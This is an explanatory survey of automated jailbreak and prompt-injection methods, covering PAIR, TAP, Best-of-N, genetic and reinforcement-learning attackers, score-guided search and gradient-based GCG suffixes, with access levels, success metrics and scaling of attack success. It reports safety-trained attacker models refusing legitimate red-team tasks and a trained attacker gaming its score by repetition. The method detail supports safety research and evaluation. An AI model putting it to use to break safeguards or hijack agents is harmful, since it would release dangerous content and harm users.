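# Jailbreak attacks by trial and error and by access to model internals: what each needs, what it costs and where it succeeds

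## What the two kinds of attack are, and what each needs to see

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model carry out a request its developers trained it to refuse. Automatic methods for finding jailbreaks fall into two families. A generate-and-test attack sends the model a prompt and uses the response to choose the next one, so anyone with an account at a chatbot provider can try it. A white-box attack computes with the model's internals, meaning its weights or the values produced inside it as it processes a prompt. This requires a copy of the target model, or at least of another model to use in its place, and how well a substitute works is one of the main open questions about white-box attacks.

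### What a model reads, and why it refuses

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The model computes a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary based on the sequence so far, then turns the scores into probabilities. Software draws the next token from those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. The model's weights are numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the intermediate results for a particular prompt. A gradient measures how much a chosen output would change in response to a small change in each of many numbers. An attacker can use gradients to estimate which change of wording would make a compliant reply more likely, without trying every change.

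The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to write. In a chat product, that includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages and often documents or search results. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes how software joins all of this into a single sequence of tokens, with special tokens marking where each speaker's part begins. Nothing in the architecture keeps the parts separate, so an instruction from the developer and a sentence in a stranger's email go through the same computation.

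Developers first train a model to continue text of every kind, then train it further on examples of good replies and human ratings of its own replies, so that it follows instructions but refuses harmful ones. No separate component handles refusal. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested how fragile this refusal is. In each of four models, they erased a pattern of activations that distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the models began to comply with many of the harmful requests. They then ran six jailbreaks, some built with gradients and others using only text. All six weakened the same pattern, by as much as 83%. The two kinds of attack may therefore differ more in how the attacker finds a successful prompt than in what that prompt does to the model.

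### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Some of the most useful experiments on this subject concern a related problem, prompt injection. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a jailbreak, in which the user works against the model's designer, from a prompt injection, in which an outsider works against the user by hiding instructions in material the model will read for the user, such as an email, a web page or a calendar entry. A jailbreak tends to release content that is dangerous to the public, while an injection usually harms a particular person, for example by deleting their files or sending their private data to a stranger.

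The attacker also faces a different obstacle. In one of the test cases that Hofer and colleagues used, the attacker wants an AI assistant to send a friendly greeting to an address the attacker has chosen. Sending a greeting would not trigger a refusal, but the attacker has to get the model to treat a line in a calendar entry as if the user had typed it, and then to call the email tool with exactly the right arguments. Success is easy to verify because AgentDojo, the simulated office in which they ran the tests, checks whether the email was sent. With a jailbreak, somebody has to decide whether the reply is harmful enough to count.

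Some search algorithms built for jailbreaking also work for prompt injection. Hofer and colleagues adapted two of them: GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which uses gradients to pick replacement tokens, and TAP, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt. An injection experiment is therefore decent evidence about which algorithm searches better, but much weaker evidence about how firmly a model refuses.

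### Levels of access

Nasr and colleagues define three levels of access to a model. With "generation only", the attacker sends inputs and sees the final text. With "logits", the attacker also gets the scores or probabilities behind that text. With white-box access, the attacker has the architecture and weights, can observe internal states and can compute any gradient. They don't list access through a fine-tuning interface, which lets customers train a hosted model on their own data, though it fits between logits and white-box access.

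At the end of 2026, the strongest closed models offer text-only access. OpenAI's *Changelog* for 3 September 2026 records that GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model at its release, does not support log probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities, which is how providers usually supply scores). The same is true of the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, because its reasoning cannot be turned off and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to drop log probabilities from any request in which the model reasons before answering. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's interface work with Claude, and lists log probabilities among the fields the layer ignores.

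An attacker at this level can still use handwritten scenarios, which need only text. Best-of-N, which sends randomly altered versions of one request until one gets through, also needs only text, as do TAP and its simpler relative PAIR. The attacker is limited by the number of attempts. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that providers cap the rate of requests and watch for abuse, and that an attacker who repeatedly sends hostile prompts can lose the account.

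Scores help because most failed prompts get similar refusals, so an attacker who sees only the text learns almost nothing about which prompt came closer to working. If the opening of the refusal had a probability of 99% for one prompt and 80% for another, an attacker who can see those probabilities knows to keep working on the second. Random search guided by token probabilities makes a small random change to the prompt and keeps it if a compliant opening becomes more probable.

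Among OpenAI's current models, the smaller or cheaper GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra can run with reasoning switched off, according to OpenAI's notes on GPT-6 Astra. The company's migration rules leave log probabilities available in that mode. Nasr and colleagues assume the attacker gets these scores for every possible token, but a developer explains in *Missing logprobs in Chat Completions response*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that a request can return at most 20 alternatives for each token. The attacker therefore can't see the score of a compliant opening that ranks below the top 20.

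A provider can grant this level of access and later withdraw it. When Google added log probabilities to Gemini on its Vertex AI platform, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) told developers that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". Developers later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests which had worked until that day now failed. In August 2026 another developer, J_Kvt, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug. The answer on Google's forum was that the 3.x models no longer return log probabilities, by design. That answer does not cover Gemini 4, which came out in November.

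Fine-tuning is an unusual level of access because it lets an attacker change a model without seeing inside it. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which a small number of harmful examples in the training data substantially weakened a model's refusals. The paper describes this as the most invasive form of white-box attack. The damage lasts because every later conversation runs on the altered model. Fine-tuning is not really a jailbreak in the sense used above, since the attacker no longer needs a clever input to get past the model's refusals.

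OpenAI is withdrawing this kind of access. It stopped new organisations from creating fine-tuning jobs on 7 May 2026, narrowed eligibility again on 2 July, and will turn away its remaining self-serve customers on 6 January 2027. Even before these restrictions, the service did not cover the company's best models. A user in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* complained that it offered only GPT-4.1 variants and, for reinforcement learning, o4-mini. By contrast, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announce general availability of supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November 2026.

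Open models come with full weights by default, as Hofer and colleagues note for Qwen and Gemma, and the same is true of Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Anyone who downloads the weights can compute gradients, read and edit activations, and get the exact probability of any reply, including one the model would never write by itself. They can also retrain the model; *End-to-end guide*, a tutorial on Google's developer forum, shows how to do this for the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4. No provider counts their attempts or suspends their account. GCG and other gradient methods work only with access to the weights, and every generate-and-test attack also works on open models, so these are the models on which researchers can compare the two families directly.

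### The target and the surrogate

An attacker who cannot see inside the target model (the one to be broken) can still compute gradients on a surrogate, a different model that the attacker fully controls. Hofer and colleagues used GCG to optimise injections on small open models, then sent the finished text to GPT-5 unchanged. Their attack was white-box on the open models and text-only on GPT-5. It used less than text-only access allows, because they did not use GPT-5's replies to guide the search.

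Whether a white-box attack works on a closed model depends on whether that model shares a weakness with the open model used to develop the attack. Generate-and-test methods can avoid this dependence by testing candidate prompts on the target itself.

Attacks such as PAIR and TAP also use another model, the attacker model, which writes candidate prompts and, unlike a surrogate, doesn't have to be broken itself. Hofer and colleagues found that, in TAP, stronger attacker models write more effective injections, while safety-trained ones sometimes refuse to write any. GPT-5 was the attacker model in their main results, including those where GPT-5 was also the target.

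### Why "black-box" and "white-box" mislead

Most papers sort attacks into black-box and white-box, but they disagree about which attacks belong in each group. Much of the disagreement is about attacks that use the model's scores, meaning its logits or output probabilities. Nasr and colleagues classify an attacker who sees logits as black-box. Coalson and Hong define white-box attacks as those that use "gradients or logits". Wu and colleagues also classify logit-based attacks as white-box, because they consider output probabilities partial internal access. Random search guided by token probabilities can therefore be black-box or white-box, depending on the paper.

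AutoDAN is a concrete case. It keeps a population of prompts, recombines and alters the best of them, and repeats, much as a breeder would. Coalson and Hong call it white-box, because the quantity it selects for is the likelihood that the model produces a harmful reply. He and colleagues count it among black-box attacks and ran it against GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI has not released. Both labels are defensible. The breeding procedure needs only some number by which to rank prompts, and the label depends on where that number comes from. (To add to the confusion, the AutoDAN that Wu and colleagues describe appears to be another method of the same name, which builds its text one token at a time with the help of gradients.)

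Wu and colleagues place GCG under both kinds of attack in the same survey. They list it first among the gradient-based white-box attacks. Later, in their account of attacks on GPT models, they list text that GCG prepared on open models among the attacks that succeed without internal access. The algorithm is the same in both places, but the first classification refers to the model GCG uses to prepare the text, and the second refers to the GPT model being attacked.

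Attacks differ in what information they use and which model it comes from, but their procedures don't separate them clearly. Nasr and colleagues describe gradient methods, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human red-teaming as versions of one loop, in which the attacker proposes candidates, scores them, selects the best and updates the method of proposing. GCG, for example, uses gradients to suggest substitutions but also tests them before it accepts one.

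| Attack | What it uses | Least access that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP | The target's replies | Text only |
| Random search guided by token probabilities | Probabilities of the target's output tokens | Scores |
| AutoDAN, selecting by the target's own likelihoods | Probability of a reply the attacker specifies | Weights, or an interface that scores text the attacker supplies |
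| GCG on the target | The target's gradients | Weights |
| GCG on a surrogate | The surrogate's gradients | Weights of the surrogate, text only on the target |

Under this scheme, AutoDAN and random search are generate-and-test attacks that also need scores, and only methods that compute with weights, gradients or activations are white-box. Having the weights does not make an attack white-box if it never uses them, so PAIR is still a generate-and-test attack when run against a downloaded copy of Llama.

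### How researchers measure success

To see how the usual measures fit together, suppose Ines is testing a chat model named Larch with ten harmful requests and allows herself five target calls for each. A target call is one reply from the model under attack. He et al., who give the most explicit definitions, count every separately generated reply, even when the provider's interface delivers several at once, and stop working on a request after the first success.

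A judge decides what counts as success: it is a model or a rule that takes the request and the reply and returns 1 or 0. Suppose Ines's judge accepts a reply on the first call for two requests, on the third call for three more, and on the fifth call for one. The other four requests never succeed. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests for which the attack works, and it means little without the number of calls behind it. He and colleagues therefore write it with the budget B attached:

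ASR@B = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Here n is the number of requests, and sᵢ is 1 if the judge accepted any of the first B replies to request i and 0 otherwise. Ines has an ASR@1 of 20%, an ASR@3 of 50% and an ASR@5 of 60%. She made 36 calls, an average of 3.6 per request. A rival who reports 60% after 100 calls per request has the same headline figure but a much worse attack. The choice of judge matters just as much. Ines's judge accepts any reply that shows willingness to comply. One that requires usable detail might reject two of her six successes, and the same replies would then give 40%.

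Instead of counting calls, other researchers add up floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps a computer performs, across every model involved. He and colleagues object that outsiders can't know this figure for a closed model, whereas anyone can count replies. They count calls to the attacker model separately, since an attack may make few calls to the target model and many to the attacker model, or the reverse.

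Ines now sends her six successful prompts, unchanged, to another company's model, Alder, and two of them work. An attack transfers when it was prepared on one model and succeeds on another. She could report the transfer rate as two out of six or two out of ten, and a reader needs to know which denominator she used.

So far each request has had its own prompt. A universal attack is a single piece of text that the attacker can attach to any request. Suppose Ines looks for one and finds a passage that works for four of the ten requests on Larch. Hofer and colleagues describe the difference as a change in what the search maximises. For a single case, the attacker looks for the text that makes one desired output most probable, while for a universal attack, the attacker looks for the text that maximises the sum of those probabilities over many cases. Universality is separate from transfer, so Ines's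 passage may work for several requests on Larch and still fail completely on Alder.

Finally, Larch's developers install a filter that stops all six of the original prompts. They might report an ASR of zero, but Ines chose those prompts before the filter existed. If she studies the filter, rebuilds her search around it and breaks five of the ten requests, she has carried out an adaptive attack, one that the attacker designs or tunes against a particular defence. Nasr and colleagues require a stricter test. They don't consider it enough to run a standard algorithm unchanged on a small budget, and they put no artificial cap on the attacker's computation, because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all, not how much computation that takes. By their standard, five calls per request are far too few to show that the filter protects the other five requests.

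## Attacks that propose prompts and keep what works

Generate-and-test attacks fit the loop of proposing, scoring, selecting and updating that Nasr and colleagues describe. The attacker might update a list of past attempts, a conversation or a model's weights. The loop ends when a judge accepts a reply or the attacker reaches the limit on calls to the target model.

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, write the goal as a search problem. The attacker wants a prompt P such that

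JUDGE(P, R) = 1, with R ~ q(P)

where q(P) is the target's probability distribution over replies to P, and R is one random draw from it. Because R is random, a prompt can fail on one call and succeed on the next without any change in wording.

### Refining prompts in conversations and in a tree

In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), the attacker model receives the harmful request and writes a candidate prompt. The target answers, the judge scores the answer, and the prompt, answer and score go back to the attacker model, which comments on what went wrong and writes a new candidate. The attacker model is given the whole history, while the target receives only the latest candidate, as if from a new user. Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations per request, each with at most three rounds, so PAIR makes at most 90 target calls per request.

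PAIR's developers settled on short conversations after trying longer ones. Most successes came from the first or second prompt in a conversation, and in conversations of more than 50 rounds the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. With the recommended settings, PAIR mostly samples many different openings and refines them only a little.

PAIR worked well on some models from 2023 and early 2024 and hardly at all on others. Out of 100 harmful requests, it succeeded on 88 against Vicuna-13B (an open model with little safety training), 73 against Gemini Pro, 48 against GPT-4, four against Llama-2-7B and none against Claude 2.1. Successful attacks took an average of ten calls against Vicuna and about 24 against GPT-4.

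TAP, introduced in *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023), replaces the separate conversations with a tree. In each round, the attacker model writes four variations of every surviving prompt. An evaluator, also a language model, discards variations that no longer ask for what the attacker wants. The rest go to the target, the evaluator rates the replies from 1 to 10, and the ten prompts with the highest ratings survive. The search ends when a reply scores 10, or after ten rounds. If nothing works and every variation stays on topic, the target receives 4 prompts in the first round, 16 in the second and 40 in each later round, for a total of 340. Most searches finish much sooner. On GPT-4-Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% of 50 requests, with an average of 22.5 calls to the target.

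Mehrotra and colleagues then removed one component at a time. Without branching, the success rate on GPT-4-Turbo fell to 48%, even though they restarted the search 40 times to make up for the missing branches. Without the off-topic check, the success rate fell only to 72%, but the average number of calls rose to 55.4. They suggest that some attacks failed because off-topic prompts can take all ten surviving places, leaving none that still ask for the harmful content.

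### Random changes, breeding and trained attackers

Best-of-N doesn't need an attacker model, because it only makes random changes to the request's letters and capitalisation. The attempts are independent, so the attacker can send them all at once. N has no natural limit, and researchers have used values in the thousands.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested whether successful alterations work reliably by resending each one 100 times. At temperature 1, the ordinary setting for random sampling, text prompts that had worked once produced a harmful reply only about 30% of the time, ranging from 15% on Gemini Pro to 46% on Claude Sonnet. At temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness, prompts tended to either work or fail consistently. Hughes and colleagues take this as evidence that the method exploits randomness in the system rather than finding patterns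 that reliably produce harmful replies. That seems right for most of the successes. But if the model would have refused the unaltered request, an alteration that works every time at temperature 0 must have changed the model's most likely reply, so some alterations do matter in themselves.

A genetic search, such as AutoDAN, makes new prompts by combining or altering the best of the old ones. Nasr and colleagues built a version for prompt injection in which Gemini 2.5 Pro altered the prompts. The model was given a sample of earlier attempts, some high-scoring and some random, with their scores, and wrote improved versions. To keep the prompts varied, the software sorted them into a grid by length and diversity and kept only the best one in each cell.

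This search could make up to 800 calls to the target model, though most runs stopped improving after 100 or 200. With no added defence, it succeeded in every test case on Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 75% of cases on GPT-5 Mini. Successful attacks took a median of 13 calls on Gemini and 58 on GPT-5 Mini.

An attacker can also train the attacker model itself. In the reinforcement-learning attack that Nasr and colleagues ran, the attacker model gets five tries per session and sees the target's output and a score after each one. The best of the five scores becomes the session's reward. They ran 32 sessions for each case, which comes to 160 target calls. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), then compares each session with the others in its group:

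Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

Here rᵢ is the reward of session i. Training makes the text of sessions with a positive A more probable and the text of sessions with a negative A less probable. If all the sessions get the same reward, the attacker model learns nothing from the case. Training against a prompt-injection detector called Data Sentinel began much like this, with proposals that all scored low. Then a few partly worked, and the attacker model quickly refined those.

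The rewards in these experiments all used the perplexity of the output the attacker wanted, a measure of how improbable that text is under the model. This required more than text-only access, because a chat interface does not usually report perplexity for text the model has not written. Reinforcement learning can in principle work from replies alone, but these experiments don't show how well.

### Searching with token probabilities

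Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, showed how much a very plain search can do with score access. The attacker adds a passage s to the request x and measures

f(s) = log P(a | x, s)

where a is the first token of a compliant reply. They allowed up to 10,000 random changes to s, keeping each one only if f rose. The search uses no gradients and no attacker model, and it needs a judge only to confirm that a compliant opening has led to a harmful answer.

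Token probabilities can save an attacker many calls because they show progress while the reply is still a refusal. Suppose a compliant opening has a probability of one in 100,000 with one version of the passage and one in 1,000 with another. An attacker who sees only text would almost certainly get a refusal from both, and would need about a thousand calls to see the better one work once. With access to the probabilities, the attacker can compare the two versions with one call each, provided the opening ranks high enough for the provider to report it. Taking the logarithm of the probability gives more weight to early progress, since moving from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 then counts as much as moving from one in 1,000 to one in ten.

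Hayase and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, used scores for a stricter goal, making GPT-3.5 produce an exact string chosen by the attacker. Their search keeps a pool of the best texts so far. A surrogate model ranks possible changes so that the attacker tests only the promising ones on the target, then uses the target's own probabilities to choose which texts stay in the pool. The surrogate can therefore reduce calls to the target even if the two models' weaknesses don't match exactly. The paper also describes a version without a surrogate.

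Scores are not always this informative. When Nasr and colleagues built their genetic search for attacks on AI agents, they found log probabilities useless as a measure of progress, so they used written feedback and a rating from a critic model instead. They don't explain why, but an agent can say many things before it calls a tool, so there may be no single opening whose probability tracks progress towards the harmful call. In their reinforcement-learning experiments, where the attacker often wanted one specific piece of text, log probabilities worked well enough as a training signal. Scores seem to help most when the attacker can specify in advance the words that would signal success.

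### The mathematics of repeated sampling

Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1% for every request in a benchmark, 100 attempts per request give an ASR of 63%. If p is 2% for half the requests in a second benchmark and zero for the rest, the average is still 1%, but 100 attempts per request break 87% of the vulnerable half and none of the others, for an ASR of 43%. After 1,000 attempts per request, the ASR is almost 100% on the first benchmark and about 50% on the second, which can't go above 50%. With one attempt per request, the expected ASR is 1% on both.

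When p varies between requests, the ASR is lower for any n above one than it would be if every request had the same average p, because extra attempts on easy requests are mostly wasted. The effect is large in practice. In *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with no special training for the task, to write random additions to harmful requests. Averaged over six target models, including Vicuna and Llama 2, the attack succeeded on 33% of requests after one attempt, 60% after ten and 79% after 100. If every request had been equally vulnerable, ten attempts would have succeeded on 98%.

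So the ASR after many attempts depends on how p varies between requests, and especially on how many requests have a p close to zero. Hughes and colleagues found a regular pattern in their Best-of-N results:

−log(ASR@N) ≈ a · N^(−b)

The constants a and b differ between models and attacks. When the ASR is high, −log(ASR) nearly equals the failure rate, 1 − ASR. Under the formula, the failure rate then follows a power law, in which every tenfold increase in attempts divides it by the same factor. If every request had the same p, the failure rate would fall exponentially, which is much faster.

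Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, show how such a curve can arise. They assume that p varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Averaging (1 − p)^N over that distribution gives, for large N,

1 − ASR@N ≈ C · N^(−α), with C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)

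where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The speed of the climb depends only on α. A small α means that many requests are nearly invulnerable and success rises slowly, while a larger α means a faster rise.

In practice, a tester makes n attempts at every request, estimates α from the number of successes on each, and projects forward from the ASR already measured:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α

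Suppose Ines, the tester from the earlier example, measures an ASR of 70% after 100 attempts and estimates α at 0.4. Making ten times as many attempts multiplies her failure rate by 0.1^0.4, or about 0.4, which lowers it from 30% to about 12%. She should therefore expect an ASR of about 88% after 1,000 attempts.

Feng and colleagues tested this with three attacks, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges, on 159 harmful requests. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the ASR after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The usual shortcut takes each request's observed success rate as its true p, so it assumes that a request that failed 100 times will never succeed. Its error was 12.04 points. For random text alterations on GPT-4.1-mini, the shortcut predicted an ASR of 77% and the new method predicted 89%, while the actual ASR was 93%.

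The same experiments show that an attack that does better with one attempt can do worse with more. A model trained to write adversarial text beat random alterations on GPT-4.1-mini at first, but random alterations had overtaken it by 15 attempts and led 93% to 75% by 1,000.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law. The paper borrows a model from physics, in which a trapped particle has to cross a barrier to escape. In slightly simplified notation, the probability that one reply to an altered request is harmful is

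p = e^(−A − H/T), capped at 1

A is a barrier that depends only on the request, H is an extra barrier that varies at random from one alteration to the next, and T is the temperature at which the target generates text. Biroli assumes that A follows a bell curve across requests and that the typical size of H also varies across requests. If an attacker takes one reply per alteration, only the average p for each request matters. Under these assumptions, the logarithm of that average also roughly follows a bell curve.

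This distribution contains fewer requests with an extremely small p than a Beta distribution does. As a result, the failure rate eventually falls faster than any fixed power of N, and the measured exponent keeps growing with more attempts. Other researchers had reported that the curve turns exponential at very large N, which Biroli attributes to the limited number of requests in a benchmark. That explanation makes sense because once only the hardest request is left, the chance that every attempt at it has failed falls as (1 − p)^N with a single value of p.

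Biroli fitted the model on up to 100 alterations and used it to predict results at 10,000, testing it on five open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of these experiments required access to the weights because they added random noise to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a language model. A smaller check with altered characters supported the same structure. The fitted model does not cover attacks such as PAIR, in which one attempt shapes the next.

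The results from Beetham and colleagues don't settle the disagreement. Their failure rate fell from 67% to 40% and then to 21%, so the second tenfold increase in attempts removed a larger share of the remaining failures than the first. Biroli's model predicts this kind of steepening, but a Beta curve also steepens at small N before it approaches a power law. Feng and colleagues offer the more direct evidence for text attacks with a budget of around a thousand attempts, because they tested real text attacks, including on a hosted model. At much larger budgets, their formula may underestimate how often attacks succeed.

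Both models assume that every request has some chance of success, however small, so both predict an eventual ASR of 100%. That would be wrong in the example with two halves. No finite test can distinguish a request with p = 0 from one with p = one in a billion, and the difference would not matter to most attackers.

Repeated sampling also gives the judge more chances to mistake a refusal for a success. If a judge makes this mistake on one refusal in 1,000, the chance of at least one false success after 1,000 refusals is 63%. Feng and colleagues treat the judge's randomness as part of each attempt, so their curves can't show whether the target complied or the judge made an error. After 1,000 random alterations on Llama-3.1-8B, one of their judges put the ASR at 98% and the other at 88%.

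### Misleading judges and uniform refusals

In PAIR and TAP the judge also steers the search, so its errors can affect the attack itself as well as the final score. If the judge misses a success, the attack continues and wastes some calls. If it accepts a failure, the attack stops and returns a prompt that doesn't work. When Mehrotra and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5-Turbo as TAP's evaluator, success on GPT-4-Turbo dropped from 84% to 4%. The weaker evaluator kept accepting failures as successes, and attacks ended after an average of only 4.4 calls.

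To choose the judge that decides whether PAIR's attacks succeed, Chao and colleagues compared six candidates with the majority verdict of three human experts on 100 prompts and replies. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, at 88%, but counted 16% of the failed attacks as jailbreaks. Llama Guard, a small open safety classifier, agreed only 76% of the time and missed 47% of the real jailbreaks, but it counted only 7% of the failed attacks as jailbreaks. They chose Llama Guard, partly because anyone can download it and reproduce the results.

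Newer judges still count failed attacks as successes. Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to score injections in TAP and compared its verdicts with AgentDojo's record of what the agent had done. The judge identified every successful attack, but only 52.3% of the attacks it accepted against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, had worked, and only 29.4% of those against GPT-5. It scored the agent's first response, and an agent that says it will take a harmful action may still fail to carry it out.

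A trained attacker can learn to exploit a flawed score. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacker model had to make the target print a particular term, and it could choose both the term and the surrounding text. It learned to repeat a string many times, which raised the score because language models tend to continue a repetition. A score raised this way gives no information about the defence under test. Nasr and colleagues checked their reported attacks by hand to make sure none relied on a trick of this kind.

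Even a perfect judge gives no guidance if every attempt fails in the same way. Nasr and colleagues note that a plain yes or no turns the search into random guessing until the first success, so they added written feedback and a ten-point rating. But Mehrotra and colleagues found that replacing TAP's ten-point scale with a yes-or-no score made almost no difference on GPT-4-Turbo, where success went from 84% to 86%. The two findings are compatible because TAP's attacker model also reads the target's replies, and a partial or hesitant answer can be informative even when its score is zero. A target that always refuses in the same few words would remove that information too. This may partly explain why PAIR and TAP rarely succeeded against Llama-2, though its safety training may simply have left fewer working prompts to find.

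### How much the attacker model matters

Safety training can make a model worse at writing attacks. Chao and colleagues tested three attacker models against Vicuna-13B. Mixtral, an open model, succeeded on 88% of requests, the smaller Vicuna on 78%, and GPT-3.5, which they list as the largest of the three, on 69%. They suggest that GPT-3.5 did worse because of its safety training and because it had trouble producing output in the required format.

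Hofer and colleagues counted refusals by the attacker model in TAP. With GPT-5-mini in that role, 37% of the outcomes they examined were empty because a refusal had broken the output format. Another 10% contained a refusal in place of the attack. In some cases the attacker model wrote a correctly formatted injection telling the target that the injection was malicious and should not be trusted. After they presented the task as a security assessment and penalised refusals in the scoring, the combined share of empty outcomes and refusals fell from about 47% to 23%.

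They also measured the effect of a stronger attacker model by running TAP with GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini and leaving everything else unchanged:

| Attack and target | ASR with GPT-5-mini as attacker | ASR with GPT-5 as attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Single-task TAP on Qwen3-4B | 36.6% | 44.6% |
| Universal TAP on Qwen3-4B | 10.7% | 45.2% |
| Single-task TAP on GPT-5 | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| Universal TAP on GPT-5 | 0.4% | 4.7% |

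The stronger attacker model helped a little when it could tailor an injection to one task, and a lot when the same injection had to work across many. Hofer and colleagues think the weaker model converged on solutions that didn't work on other tasks. On a single task, feedback from the target can make up for mediocre proposals, because the search only has to find something that works once. For a universal injection, the attacker model has to propose something that works in many situations.

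GPT-5 also refused less often than GPT-5-mini, which may account for some of the gain, and the experiment doesn't separate this from skill. An ASR for PAIR or TAP therefore depends on the attacker model as well as the target. Both attacker models have since been superseded, so the results, especially the universal ones, may understate what the same search could do now.

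## Attacks that use gradients, activations or weights

Many white-box attacks on text models are variants of Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to pick replacement tokens in the prompt. An attacker who has the weights can also change the model, which isn't possible through prompting.

### How GCG searches for a suffix

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, treat a jailbreak as a minimisation problem. The attacker leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix, a passage of 20 tokens that doesn't have to make sense to a reader. The search looks for the suffix s with the lowest loss:

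L(s) = −log p(y | x, s)

Here x is the request and y is a fixed opening in which the model agrees to help. The probability of the opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Suppose Ines has Larch's weights and picks a three-token opening whose tokens have probabilities of 1%, 50% and 80% under Larch. The opening's probability is then 0.4%, and the loss (with natural logarithms) is about 5.5. If a better suffix raises the three token probabilities to 50%, 90% and 90%, the opening's probability rises to about 40% and the loss falls to 0.9.

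Random search guided by token probabilities uses the same kind of score, but only for the first token. Zou and colleagues thought one token was too few, because a suffix could make an agreeable first word likely by changing the subject, for instance by asking for a joke. They used a longer opening that repeats the request. They did not specify the rest of the reply, because many answers would satisfy an attacker and there is no way to know beforehand which one the model would be most likely to give.

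The hard part is choosing the tokens. The Llama models of the time had a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so there are more than 10^90 possible 20-token suffixes, and 640,000 possible single-token swaps for each one. GCG uses the gradient to choose which swaps to test.

Software can represent a token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for each token in the vocabulary, where the token in use has a 1 and all the others have a 0. Multiplying this vector by a table of weights gives the token's embedding. Nobody can type a mixture of two tokens, but the multiplication works just as well with fractions, so the loss has a gradient with respect to every entry in the list. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, write the entry for token v as

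gᵥ = ∇L · eᵥ

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding now in that position, and eᵥ is the embedding of v. The more negative gᵥ is, the more the loss should fall if v replaced the current token. A single backward pass through the model gives this estimate for all 640,000 swaps.

GCG then shortlists the 256 most promising tokens for each position, which makes 5,120 possible swaps. It draws 512 of them at random, runs each altered suffix through the model to get its exact loss, keeps the suffix with the lowest loss and starts again. The method is greedy because it always takes the best candidate at each step. The published version does this even if all 512 candidates are worse than the current suffix.

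Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps with 512 candidates each, so one suffix took 256,000 evaluations and 500 gradient computations. An undated plain-language account by Zou, Wang and colleagues, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, puts the number of candidates at about 200 per step, which would mean 100,000 evaluations. The evaluations account for most of the computation, but they are not target calls, because the model only scores a given opening and doesn't write a reply.

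GCG therefore never uses the gradient to make the final choice. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the computed gradient with a predicted one and leaves the rest of GCG unchanged. The prediction doesn't have to be exact, since a bad suggestion wastes only one evaluation. Measuring how much better the gradient's suggestions are than random ones requires experiments that run both.

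The rest of the search also matters a great deal. AutoPrompt, an older method, uses the same kind of gradient and can test just as many candidates per step, but it picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there. Zou and colleagues gave both methods 500 steps to make a model print a given harmful sentence exactly. GCG succeeded on 88% of sentences with Vicuna-7B and 57% with Llama-2-7B, while AutoPrompt succeeded on 25% and 3%. The gap was much smaller when any reply that attempted the request counted as a success, with GCG at 99% and AutoPrompt at 95% on Vicuna, and 56% and 45% on Llama-2.

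GCG finds a universal suffix by minimising the sum of the losses over several requests. Zou and colleagues added requests one at a time, each only after the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. With 25 requests, each candidate suffix needs 25 evaluations, so a full run could take up to 6.4 million evaluations. One suffix made this way for Llama-2-7B worked on 84% of 100 new requests.

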